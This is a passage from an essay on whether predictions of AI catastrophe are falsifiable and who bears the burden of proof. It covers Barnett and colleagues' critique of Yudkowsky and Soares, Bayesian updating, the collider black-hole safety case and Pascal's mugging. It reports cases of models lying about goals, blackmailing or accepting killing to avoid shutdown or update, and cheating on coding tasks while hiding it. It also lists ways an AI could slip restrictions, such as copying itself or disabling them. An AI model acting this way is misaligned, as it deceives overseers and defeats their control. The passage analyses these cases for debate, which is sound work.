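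One commenter who shared MIRI's outlook predicted that researchers would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend). Anyone can check that prediction, but plenty of optimists would have made it too, so if it comes true, that is little evidence about who is right.

### The charge against the book

Barnett returned to the subject the next year with his co-founders, Erdil and Besiroglu. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) examined Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's thesis, as quoted in the LessWrong post *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

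Barnett and colleagues say the book never states its premises clearly. The chapter with the main argument contains a fictional dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but almost no research on real AI systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof, but they want a theory that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems. They call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

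Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to events afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about AI long before today's language models existed. Barnett and colleagues say the two did not foresee such models, or that it would be fairly easy to make them behave in a friendly way, and later claimed their theory had allowed for this all along. Either Yudkowsky and Soares have reinterpreted their old claims, or the claims were always too vague to conflict with anything.

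The complaint about premises is partly about style. S.K., a LessWrong commenter who replied to the essay point by point, restated the book's argument in about a sentence per chapter, including the claims that training gives an AI goals that at best correlate with what its developers rewarded, and that nobody can yet look inside an AI well enough to find out what those goals are. S.K. called the metaphors an unfortunate quirk that makes the arguments look worse than they are. Since a reader could extract the premises, their vagueness was not a good reason to dismiss the book, though this doesn't show that anyone can test them.

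### Alien drives or human drives?

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence. On the book's website, in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they list six cases:

1. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write self-propagating malware.
2. In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update.
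3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks. One user said it apologised when he caught it and then cheated again where it was harder to spot.
4. xAI's Grok made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
6. Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions, in some cases to the point of psychosis or suicide.

They say these cases are what one would expect if AI systems have "alien drives", meaning strange motives that usually lead to helpful behavior but fail to in unusual conditions. They contrast this with the view that it is easy to make AI nice.

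Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours are human. Hitler, for example, was a real person and wildly antisemitic. They think the list therefore supports a "human drives" theory and counts against the book. They add that the behaviours are rare. They also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares, who seem happy for people to make humans more intelligent, should not object to a superintelligent AI that is morally similar to a human.

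S.K. answers that almost no ordinary human would start calling himself MechaHitler after being told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, roughly the instruction xAI had given Grok. S.K. also mentions an unexplained obsession with spirals that several models developed, and adds that if AI does have human drives, making it safe may be no easier than keeping the Germans from embracing Nazism would have been.

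The two sides use "alien" in different senses. It can mean unlike any human motive or unlike what the developers intended. Antisemitic outbursts are evidence against the first and for the second, since xAI presumably did not want a chatbot that praised Hitler. The argument for catastrophe needs only the second. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader had reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues, made this point, saying that any single human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too. Another commenter replied that this was a new argument, not Yudkowsky and Soares's. The reply is a fair defence of the essay, but much of the danger would remain even if AI motives were not alien in the first sense.

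More recent research doesn't settle the matter for either side. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes simulated tests in which researchers gave 16 models from several companies a reason to misbehave, such as the threat of a shutdown. In one scenario, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 96% of the time. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), Anthropic now thinks this kind of behaviour came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If so, the model learned the behaviour from human writing, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, although the writers were imagining how a machine would behave. But Anthropic had not meant to teach it this behaviour, which is Yudkowsky and Soares's point.

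In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the worry about alien drives seriously but finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AI of intermediate ability.

### What friendly behaviour shows

Millions of people use AI every day, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues treat this as direct evidence against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website replies that companies kept training these models until they sounded friendly. The models would sound friendly whatever was going on inside them, so their friendliness is weak evidence.

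Barnett and colleagues object that anyone's good behavior could be said to hide bad intentions. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone. Both explanations fit what she did, but nobody takes the second seriously without specific evidence.

Yudkowsky had told a similar story with the opposite moral in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024). A salesman for an investment scheme points out that every investor who withdrew money after two years got back 144% of it. He calls this an empirical fact and dismisses talk of fraud as theory. But a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money, would have made the same payments as an honest fund. To tell them apart, an investor has to ask how common each is among people who promise 20% a year.

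Bayes' rule applies to both stories in the same way. An observation that is equally likely under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds. Most people start out believing that very few coworkers are poisoners and that many people who promise huge, safe returns are crooks, and they have plenty of experience to support both beliefs. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI. The disagreement over whether AI is more like the coworker or the fund manager is therefore about priors, and saying "unfalsifiable" or "empirical" doesn't help to settle it.

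The coworker's cookies are evidence of what she is like, because nobody trained her to bring them. A chatbot's agreeableness is weaker evidence when a company has trained it to be agreeable. Friendly behaviour in situations the training never covered is stronger evidence, and Barnett and colleagues point out that people put AI into such situations all the time. S.K. replies that no current AI could take over or survive without people, so one that aimed to take over would gain nothing by trying yet.

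Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against assuming that lessons from today's models will carry over to superintelligence. They should apply that warning to the models' bad behaviour as well as the good. If the six cases are evidence for their theory, the absence of such cases would have been evidence against it. Suppose the chance of seeing failures like these by now was 90% if AI is hard to make safe and 60% if it is easy. Seeing them multiplies the odds that it is hard by 1.5. Seeing none would have multiplied those odds by 0.1/0.4, or one quarter. One LessWrong commenter suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares would have been just as confident if none of the six had happened, in which case they can't count the six in their favour.

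### Is the theory that is easiest to refute the best one?

The salesman in Yudkowsky's story also boasts that his forecast is falsifiable. He promises that investors will get their money in two years, while his critic says only that the scheme might or might not have collapsed by then. Yudkowsky responds by comparing the theory that a coin always lands heads with the theory that it is fair. A single toss has an even chance of refuting the first theory and no chance of refuting the second, but that is no reason to believe that coins in the street always land heads.

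He is right that being easy to refute doesn't make a theory probable. But ten heads in a row still count heavily against the fair-coin theory, favouring the rival theory by a factor of 1,024. The critic in the story could likewise say how likely the scheme is to collapse each year, and after enough years without a collapse he ought to admit that he was probably wrong. An advocate who won't give a date for a catastrophe can still give probabilities, and others can hold her to them.

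The salesman is also a caricature, as several readers complained. A sensible empiricist would look at the history of investment fraud as well as this one fund's payments. Unlike the salesman, Barnett and colleagues accept that people can predict things nobody has seen, and they argue in detail about which theory of AI training is better.

### A relation between two theories

Barnett's 2024 comment led to a long exchange about what "unfalsifiable" means. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, argued that falsifiability is a symmetric relation between two theories. Calling theory X unfalsifiable means that X and some rival Y predict the same things, so Y is just as unfalsifiable. If MIRI and the optimists expect the same events until it is too late to act, neither can use the lack of a test against the other. A sceptic should instead say that he finds catastrophe less likely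 on other grounds.

Kokotajlo has also used the cartoon of a dog sitting calmly in a burning room. Someone predicts that the room will get hotter and that the dog will then die. The first prediction is a good test against people who say the fire will go out, but not against people who agree that the room will get hotter and think the dog will somehow be all right. He thinks the debate over AI has moved from the first disagreement to the second. Most people used to say that human-level AI was not coming. Now they think it is, but they say it won't kill anyone and that the claim that it will is unfalsifiable.

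Martin Randall answered that falsifiability isn't symmetric, meaning that a claim can be falsifiable when its negation isn't. If Jesus comes tomorrow, "Jesus will not come again" is false. If he doesn't, "Jesus will come again" isn't falsified, however long we wait, because he might still come later. Randall also compared three theories that end with "the sky is green", "the sky is not green" and "the sky could be green or not green". Anyone can test the first two by looking up, but that doesn't test the third.

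Kokotajlo replied that a believer in the Second Coming presumably gives it some small chance of happening tomorrow, so each uneventful day counts slightly against it. He added that a single observation almost never rules out a scientific theory for good, and that evidence usually builds up in small steps.

Randall is right that "falsifiable" ordinarily means that an observation could contradict the claim. He is also right that a theory can be empty by itself, without anyone naming a rival. His third theory, for example, is empty about the sky. Kokotajlo is right about evidence, because a likelihood ratio always compares two hypotheses. Anyone who says "there is no evidence for that" should therefore be able to name the hypothesis they are comparing it with.

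The prediction that AI will one day cause a catastrophe has the same form as the prediction of the Second Coming. It has no deadline, so it can't be refuted, although a catastrophe would refute its denial. If that were a reason to prefer the denial, it would also be a reason to deny every other open-ended prediction, including the prediction that a large asteroid will hit the Earth again.

Kokotajlo still found the concept of unfalsifiability useful. He thought people deserve less trust if they avoid any forecast that might embarrass them, as fortune-tellers and pundits do. He thought MIRI was better than the average intellectual in this respect, though not the best. Barnett said he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's own views unfalsifiable, since Kokotajlo had made many detailed forecasts. Kokotajlo describes those views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme. The charge of unfalsifiability therefore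 applies to how some advocates argue, and a person can expect something close to what MIRI expects without being open to that charge.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A commenter in the same exchange drew predictions from MIRI's first blog post, published in 2007, including that an AI can make money, be charismatic, cure cancer and prove the Riemann hypothesis. He thought they had aged very well but called them unfalsifiable. If Claude had lacked charisma in 2025, for instance, that would not have shown that no AI can be charismatic.

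In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The commenter had been right that the prediction was unfalsifiable, but the prediction was also true. "An AI can prove it" is an existence claim, like "a non-white swan exists", so no number of failed attempts could have refuted it. If MIRI had written "an AI will prove it by 2020", the claim would have been falsifiable and false. It would have been a mistake to dismiss the original claim because nobody could refute it.

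It is tempting to conclude that MIRI's warning is now confirmed as well. But the proof supports only one premise of the warning, that AI can become very capable. Imagine a reader in 2007 who considers three possibilities and thinks about how likely each makes such a proof by 2026:

- AI stays weak: 50%, with a 1% chance of a proof.
- AI becomes powerful and people control it: 40%, with a 20% chance.
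- AI becomes powerful and causes a catastrophe: 10%, with a 20% chance.

After the proof, the three probabilities are about 5%, 76% and 19%. Her estimate of catastrophe has nearly doubled because the first possibility is now so unlikely. But she still considers control four times as likely as catastrophe, as she did before the proof. A reader like Barnett, who already expected powerful AI, has learned almost nothing from the proof about whether such AI will kill people.

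Others besides MIRI showed this kind of foresight. Commenters observed that futurists such as Ray Kurzweil had also predicted very capable AI. They also noted that MIRI had expected it to come from a small group with clever algorithms rather than from enormous amounts of computing power. Another reader of Barnett and colleagues added that AI researchers knew long ago that a program may earn its reward in ways nobody intended. In 1998, for example, two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start.

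Yudkowsky has also made at least one falsifiable prediction that failed. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". This failure is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's confidence less, though Shariatmadari rightly adds that a serial doom-monger can still turn out to be right.

### A danger that science might not see

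Most of this argument assumes that if the danger is real, a good enough theory would let people detect it early. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask whether that assumption is correct, without taking a side on whether the danger is real.

Suppose Alice is sure that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it is pointing at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. They decide to settle the question with a model. The model can be inaccurate in many ways and still be useful, but it has to include the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the travel time. In a model with a stationary Moon, the rocket would arrive safely, but they couldn't use that result to test Bob's argument.

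Kovarik and colleagues then do the same for an argument about AI. Its conclusion is that if an AI pursued almost any goal to the extreme, humanity would die out. It has four steps:

1. People can't specify exactly what they value, because concepts such as happiness are too hard to define.
2. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to take its surroundings apart for resources.
3. If it goes far enough, people will die, since they need those surroundings to live.
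4. Restrictions won't stop a sufficiently powerful AI. It could act through people, copy itself, disable the restriction or do something nobody foresaw.

Each step implies a requirement for a useful model. The first rules out any model in which the AI simply chooses between an action called "help" and one called "harm". The second requires that the AI be able to take apart nearly everything around it, which it can't do in most computer games. The third requires an outcome that represents human extinction, so a boat-racing game in which the captain might drown isn't enough. The fourth requires that the model allow at least one of those ways around a restriction. The model's designers must also have tried to make it resemble reality.

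The real world meets all these conditions, but nobody can work out mathematically what a very powerful AI would do in it. Experts can do that for toy problems and some forms of poker, but such models leave out most of what the argument is about. Every condition makes a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a rigorous theoretical answer may be out of reach. Experiments might require building the systems that people are worried about. They conclude that existing scientific methods might be unable to show whether the risk is real.

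They offer this only as a possibility, and they mention a way around it: studying parts of the problem separately in simpler models. The circling cyclist already illustrates the first step. Still, if they are right about the argument as a whole, a failure to demonstrate the danger is weak evidence of safety, because the demonstration could fail even if the danger were real. The failure doesn't help advocates either, because it is also what we would expect if there were no danger.

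### What a quiet year would show

Some people who predict an AI catastrophe expect serious incidents first, while others expect AI to behave well until it is strong enough not to need to. Yudkowsky and Soares stress the gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to win, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp gap. They think AI will pass through a middle stage in which, like Microsoft today, it is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. People could find and fix problems during that stage.

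Suppose an analyst divides her probability among three hypotheses and considers how likely a year without a serious incident is under each.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of a quiet year | After a quiet year | After a year with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe with warnings | 20% | 0.30 | 8% | 67% |
| Catastrophe without warnings | 20% | 0.95 | 24% | 5% |
| No catastrophe | 60% | 0.90 | 68% | 29% |

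The overall chance of a quiet year is (0.20 × 0.30) + (0.20 × 0.95) + (0.60 × 0.90) = 0.79. If the year is quiet, her total for catastrophe becomes:

(0.06 + 0.19) / 0.79 ≈ 32%

Her probability of a catastrophe was 40% before, and an incident would have raised it to about 71%. So evidence can move her belief in either direction, even though no single year could prove it false.

But about three-quarters of the remaining 32% is catastrophe without warnings, which is harder to test. If the same chances apply again, a second quiet year would bring the total down to about 29%, after which it would stop falling. From the fourth year it would rise slowly, because she thinks a quiet year has a 0.95 chance before an unannounced catastrophe but a 0.90 chance in a safe world, where minor failures might still cause an incident. An advocate who relied on that effect would be treating quiet years as a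 sign of danger and would have to defend the difference between the two figures. If both were 0.90, the total would settle at 25%.

The example also shows how to recognise an advocate who is revising his theory to protect it. After a quiet year, he may reasonably raise his probability of catastrophe without warnings from 20% to 24%, but his total probability of catastrophe has to fall. If he used to expect warnings, sees none and still says 40%, he is protecting his theory in the same way as Sagan's man with the dragon.

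This works only if people agree beforehand on what counts as an incident. The attack during AISI's test in July 2026 harmed nobody and happened under unusual conditions. An advocate can easily call it a warning and a sceptic a malfunction, and if they decide only afterwards, each will probably choose the answer that suits him.

### More theology than science?

In the last section of their essay, Barnett and colleagues call the book's method "more theology than science". They mean that Yudkowsky and Soares build untestable theories about idealised, immensely powerful beings, support them with long chains of abstract reasoning, explain them through parables, and arrive at a final judgement in which people either solve alignment completely or all die. They contrast this with belief in a flat Earth, which they say is wrong but not theological, since it at least began with things people observed.

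This criticism is partly fair, because the book relies on parables, which make it hard to tell which premise a critic has to attack. But a theory is not faulty because it involves powerful beings or reaches an alarming conclusion. Engineers at several companies are trying to build superintelligence, and as they get closer they can examine what they have built, whereas theologians cannot examine God. The thesis in the book's title is also easier to falsify than most predictions of doom. It is false if somebody builds a superintelligence with current methods and people are still alive and well long afterwards.

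That test exists in principle, but nobody can run it safely. The thesis is therefore unfalsifiable in practice because of the kind of danger it describes, not because Yudkowsky and Soares designed it to escape a test. A LessWrong commenter remarked that the thing to be suspicious of is great confidence in a claim that nobody can test in practice. Such a claim has to rest on priors and arguments, which are seldom good enough to support a figure like 95%. The same applies to very low figures. One sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance that a single being will dominate all others within ten years below 0.001%, but admitted that this was a guess.

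A claim that is unfalsifiable in principle deserves less patience. For example, "AI may be plotting against us in a way that will never make any difference to what it does" is compatible with everything that could happen. People may dismiss it without refuting it, because it would give them no reason to act differently even if it were true. Few advocates say anything like this, though some come close when they explain away all good behaviour by AI and won't say what would change their minds.

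Revising a claim after the fact is a fault in the person defending it, but it gives readers no grounds for calling the claim false. They needn't count the revised version as evidence of foresight, or consider it again until its defender names a new result that it rules out, as astronomers did when they said where to look for Neptune. It is hard to say how much Yudkowsky and Soares have revised their claims in this way. Yudkowsky argued years ago that an AI could understand what people want and not care, so a chatbot that understands its users doesn't contradict his view. One that also reliably does what they want is more of a problem for it, and he would have a better defence if he had said in advance how much of that behaviour to expect.

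Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three questions that the book does not settle and perhaps can't: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Researchers can work on the first question with every new model, and the answer to the third is emerging as time passes. Nobody can safely test the second, and a person shouldn't be more confident that everyone will die than that a misaligned AI would succeed.

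## Do high stakes shift the burden onto those who dismiss the danger?

Many advocates of precaution agree that nobody can prove AI will cause a catastrophe. They argue that proof isn't needed, because a danger this large deserves precautions even if it is unlikely, and that anyone who wants to ignore it should have to show that it is very unlikely.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) made a slogan of the idea that the worse a disaster would be, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and contrasted fearmongering with serious discussion of actual risks.

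Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. A criminal court accepts the opposite error, letting some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price thinks wrongly ignoring AI risk would be far worse than wrongly worrying about it, so the bar for raising the concern is low and the bar for dismissing it is "exceedingly high", even for experts in the field.

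His main historical case is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets, called O-rings, might fail in the cold forecast for the next day's launch. When Thiokol recommended a delay, a NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven people aboard. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that the managers had wanted proof that the launch was unsafe, when the usual practice was to demand proof that it was safe.

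The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger disaster, found that NASA's managers put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and the crews died on two of them, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

Seven lives were at stake on either estimate, so the managers' worst mistake was about the probability. If 1 in 100,000 had been right, the launch might have been a reasonable risk. The case strongly supports listening to people who understand the machine, but it gives less support to the idea that high stakes alone shift the burden of proof. Price acknowledges that nobody knows a future AI as well as Boisjoly knew the boosters, though he notes that many leading AI scientists are worried.

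### What a mistake would cost

Price's principle predates the AI debate. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

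The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses and can instead report a probability and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply and said that anyone who settles on a probability has still accepted the claim that this probability is correct.

Rudner has a point, but Jeffrey's division of labour is safer. Suppose a scientist believes the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% but reports 5% because a catastrophe would be so terrible. If the government then multiplies that 5% by the size of the loss, it counts the stakes twice.

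The usual rule for deciding keeps the two apart:

take the precaution if p × L > C

A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the disaster, p, exceeds C / L, where C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it would avert if the disaster happened.

Suppose a library director could spend $2,000 to move a collection out of the basement for the winter. She thinks there is a 1 in 200 chance that a pipe will burst. If the collection is paperbacks worth $100,000, her expected loss is $500 and she should leave them where they are. If it is medieval manuscripts worth $10 million, her expected loss is $50,000 and she should move them. The higher stakes lower the probability needed to justify the move from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000, but they don't make the pipe more likely to burst, so a plumber who says it will probably hold is right in both cases.

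The same rule can justify precautions against an improbable AI catastrophe. Suppose a $10 billion government safety programme would cut the risk of AI killing all 8 billion people by a tenth. If the government values each life at $1 million, far less than American agencies do, a tenth of the total loss is $800 trillion, so the programme is worth funding if the risk without it exceeds 1 in 80,000. Someone who puts that risk at 1 in 1,000 should support the programme, and someone who puts it at 1 in a million should oppose it, though neither expects a catastrophe.

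The "one in ten" figure also needs support. If the programme would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, L is zero and the programme isn't justified, however large the danger. Even if sceptics must take the risk seriously because the stakes are high, advocates still have to give some reason to think their precaution would work.

### The fear of a black hole

In 2008 the European physics laboratory CERN was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some people feared that it would make a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. The chemist Otto Rössler sued CERN, as Derek Leben recalls in *Pascal’s Artificial Intelligence Wager*. This and other legal actions failed on grounds other than the scientific or safety issues, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole*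 (2010).

In his dispute with Häggström, Devdatt Dubhashi compared the fear of superintelligence with the fear that the collider would create a black hole. The comparison is natural for a sceptic because the collider has run for years without destroying the Earth. But the physicists did more than dismiss the fear. According to Physics World, John Ellis of CERN said his colleagues had taken months out of their research to answer it.

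The main result was a long paper by Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Their argument has three layers, and each one matters only if the one before it fails:

1. Tiny black holes should evaporate almost instantly. Stephen Hawking predicted this, and physicists have since derived it in several independent ways.
2. If they don't evaporate, nature has already run the experiment. Cosmic rays strike the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce, so they would have been making the same black holes for billions of years. Most would start out with an electric charge, which would slow them down until the Earth trapped them. The Earth has survived.
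3. If they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, the Earth's survival shows less. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the planet, while one made in the collider might stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore calculated how fast a trapped one would grow. In some scenarios it would need longer than the sun will last. In the others, black holes from cosmic rays would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, and astronomers can see such stars that are over a billion years old.

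Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's safety group used their paper and went further. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* says that the collisions "present no danger". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that the group relied on the Earth's continued existence as evidence, although Giddings and Mangano had conceded that the Earth might not trap black holes in every scenario.

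Dubhashi's comparison therefore helps him less than it seems to. Critics named a mechanism, and the people building the machine answered it in detail. They could point to cosmic rays, which have hit Earth for billions of years without harm. There is no such record for superintelligent machines, and nobody has a comparable argument that they are safe. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio complains in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that people who tell him not to worry can't describe a method that would reliably control even today's advanced systems.

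### When the safety argument is wrong

Even a detailed safety argument can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability only on the assumption that its argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

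P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then 1 in a million. The chance that the argument is sound and a catastrophe happens anyway adds only about 1 in a billion. The reader should therefore put the risk at just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

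A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Physicists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

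Physicists also made a mistake in the safety case for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York State. They relied on the fact that planets and stars had survived cosmic rays. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people would find their own planet intact even in a universe where most planets are destroyed, since no observers would survive on the others. When they corrected the argument, they still estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

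The weak spot in the calculation is the 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues chose that figure for illustration, and the answer of one in a million comes almost entirely from it. A physicist who thinks the chance of disaster would be only one in a billion even if every safety argument failed should keep their estimate of the risk at about one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that their 1 in 1,000 figure is the hardest to estimate. But they think anyone who relies on a very low figure should argue for it, and they concluded that CERN's report should not be the last word.

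The calculation does rule out some claims to certainty. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. An algebra mistake is far more likely than that, so the figure can't be anyone's real degree of confidence.

It also works against very high estimates. Suppose an advocate has an argument that, if sound, makes catastrophe 99% likely. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 5% in that case, her estimate should be about 80%.

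Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide to how much risk from AI would be tolerable. He puts the aviation risk at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. No single safety argument could easily meet that standard. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk if it were flawed would have to be below 1 in 10,000. Several independent arguments would do better, which is a strength of Giddings and Mangano's three layers. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

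### Pascal's wager and the mugger

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God, because they give up little by believing and might otherwise lose eternal happiness. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the argument holds however unlikely God is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see the same reasoning, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in advocates who count everyone who might ever be born among the victims of extinction. Preventing extinction would then always be everyone's top priority.

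Pascal's mugging is a version of the problem without infinities. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a fortune the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. Unless the probability Pascal assigns to the promise falls as fast as the offer grows, he should eventually hand over his wallet under the rule of multiplying probability by value.

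Price and Bengio both answer that the probabilities in the AI case aren't tiny. Bengio cites a survey from December 2023 in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of harm on the scale of extinction. That answer is enough for anyone who accepts such figures, but it gives a sceptic who puts the chance at one in a trillion no reason to change their mind. An advocate who replies that the stakes are high enough to matter even at those odds is making the same argument as Pascal's mugger.

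Putting a limit on the stakes helps. Suppose a stranger threatens to kill all 8 billion people unless a passer-by gives him $5, and she thinks there is one chance in a hundred billion billion that he can do it. Her expected loss is less than a ten-billionth of a life, so she can keep her money. The mugger succeeds only if he can name any number of victims he likes. The $10 billion programme passed the test at 1 in 80,000 without counting anyone who hasn't been born yet. Future people may well matter, but an argument for precaution that doesn't rely on them avoids this objection.

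### Dangers on both sides

Someone might object that if tiny risks count, so does the risk that dropping a pencil could end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Better safe than sorry*, a parody on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, applies the idea to the collider. It demands that CERN start the machine at once and keep it running until somebody proves that it is safe to turn off, because aliens might visit next year and find it laughable that people have not yet produced a Higgs boson.

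Nobody has a reason to expect that visit, but there are reasons to fear both building advanced AI and going without it. AI might help people survive a pandemic, for example. Suppose a long pause in AI development would cut the risk of extinction by AI from 3% to 2% but raise the risk from everything else from 1% to 1.4%. The total risk would fall by 0.6 percentage points, so the pause would be worthwhile if it had no other drawbacks. If the other risks rose to 2.5% instead, the pause would make extinction more likely.

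Because the loss is the same on both sides, high stakes favour neither the people who want the pause nor those who oppose it. The two groups still have to argue about probabilities.

Precautions can also lead to more deaths from ordinary causes. Bengio thinks it may be worth it to "find the cure for cancer a bit later" if the time goes into making AI safe. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so a ten-year delay could lead to up to 100 million deaths. On a simple count of lives, the delay would have to cut the risk of losing 8 billion people by at least 1.25 percentage points to offset those deaths.

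If the risk is 0.38%, as the median forecaster in the 2022 tournament estimated, the pause can't be worth it, because the whole risk is smaller than the reduction needed to justify it. If the risk is 3%, as the AI experts estimated, the pause is worth it only if it would remove more than 40% of that risk. A much smaller reduction would be enough if future generations were counted, so two people who agree on every probability may still disagree about the pause.

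### Estimates that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using those medians at all. They argue that even an excellent record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate a very small risk. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. Showing from their scores, with 95% confidence, that she is the worse forecaster would take on the order of 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

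They also think forecasters tend to overestimate the risk. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning a 0% chance to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to choose the top of her range.

They reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Price about the burden. A government that limits people's freedom must be able to explain why, and they argue that it shouldn't base those limits on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore expect whoever calls for restrictions on AI to justify the estimates behind them. They recommend policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible.

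Price, like Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks the burden should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. But Price worries about ignoring a real danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry about coercing people because of a guess. Which mistake matters more depends on the proposal. Coercion is a bigger concern with a ban on developing AI, which would coerce a great many people, than with a grant for safety research, which coerces hardly anyone.

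They also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, a reader, rightly replied on their newsletter AI Snake Oil that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restrictions would raise it. He supported policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked, also rightly, whether they shouldn't help if it is high too.

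Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defended forecasts of rare events as useful for policy in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). One reason to agree is that a decision often requires only a rough estimate. The threshold for the $10 billion programme was 1 in 80,000, and both tournament medians would still be above it if the forecasters had exaggerated a hundredfold. But the two medians can lead to opposite answers about the pause, and then the unreliability of the numbers is a serious problem.

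### Radical uncertainty

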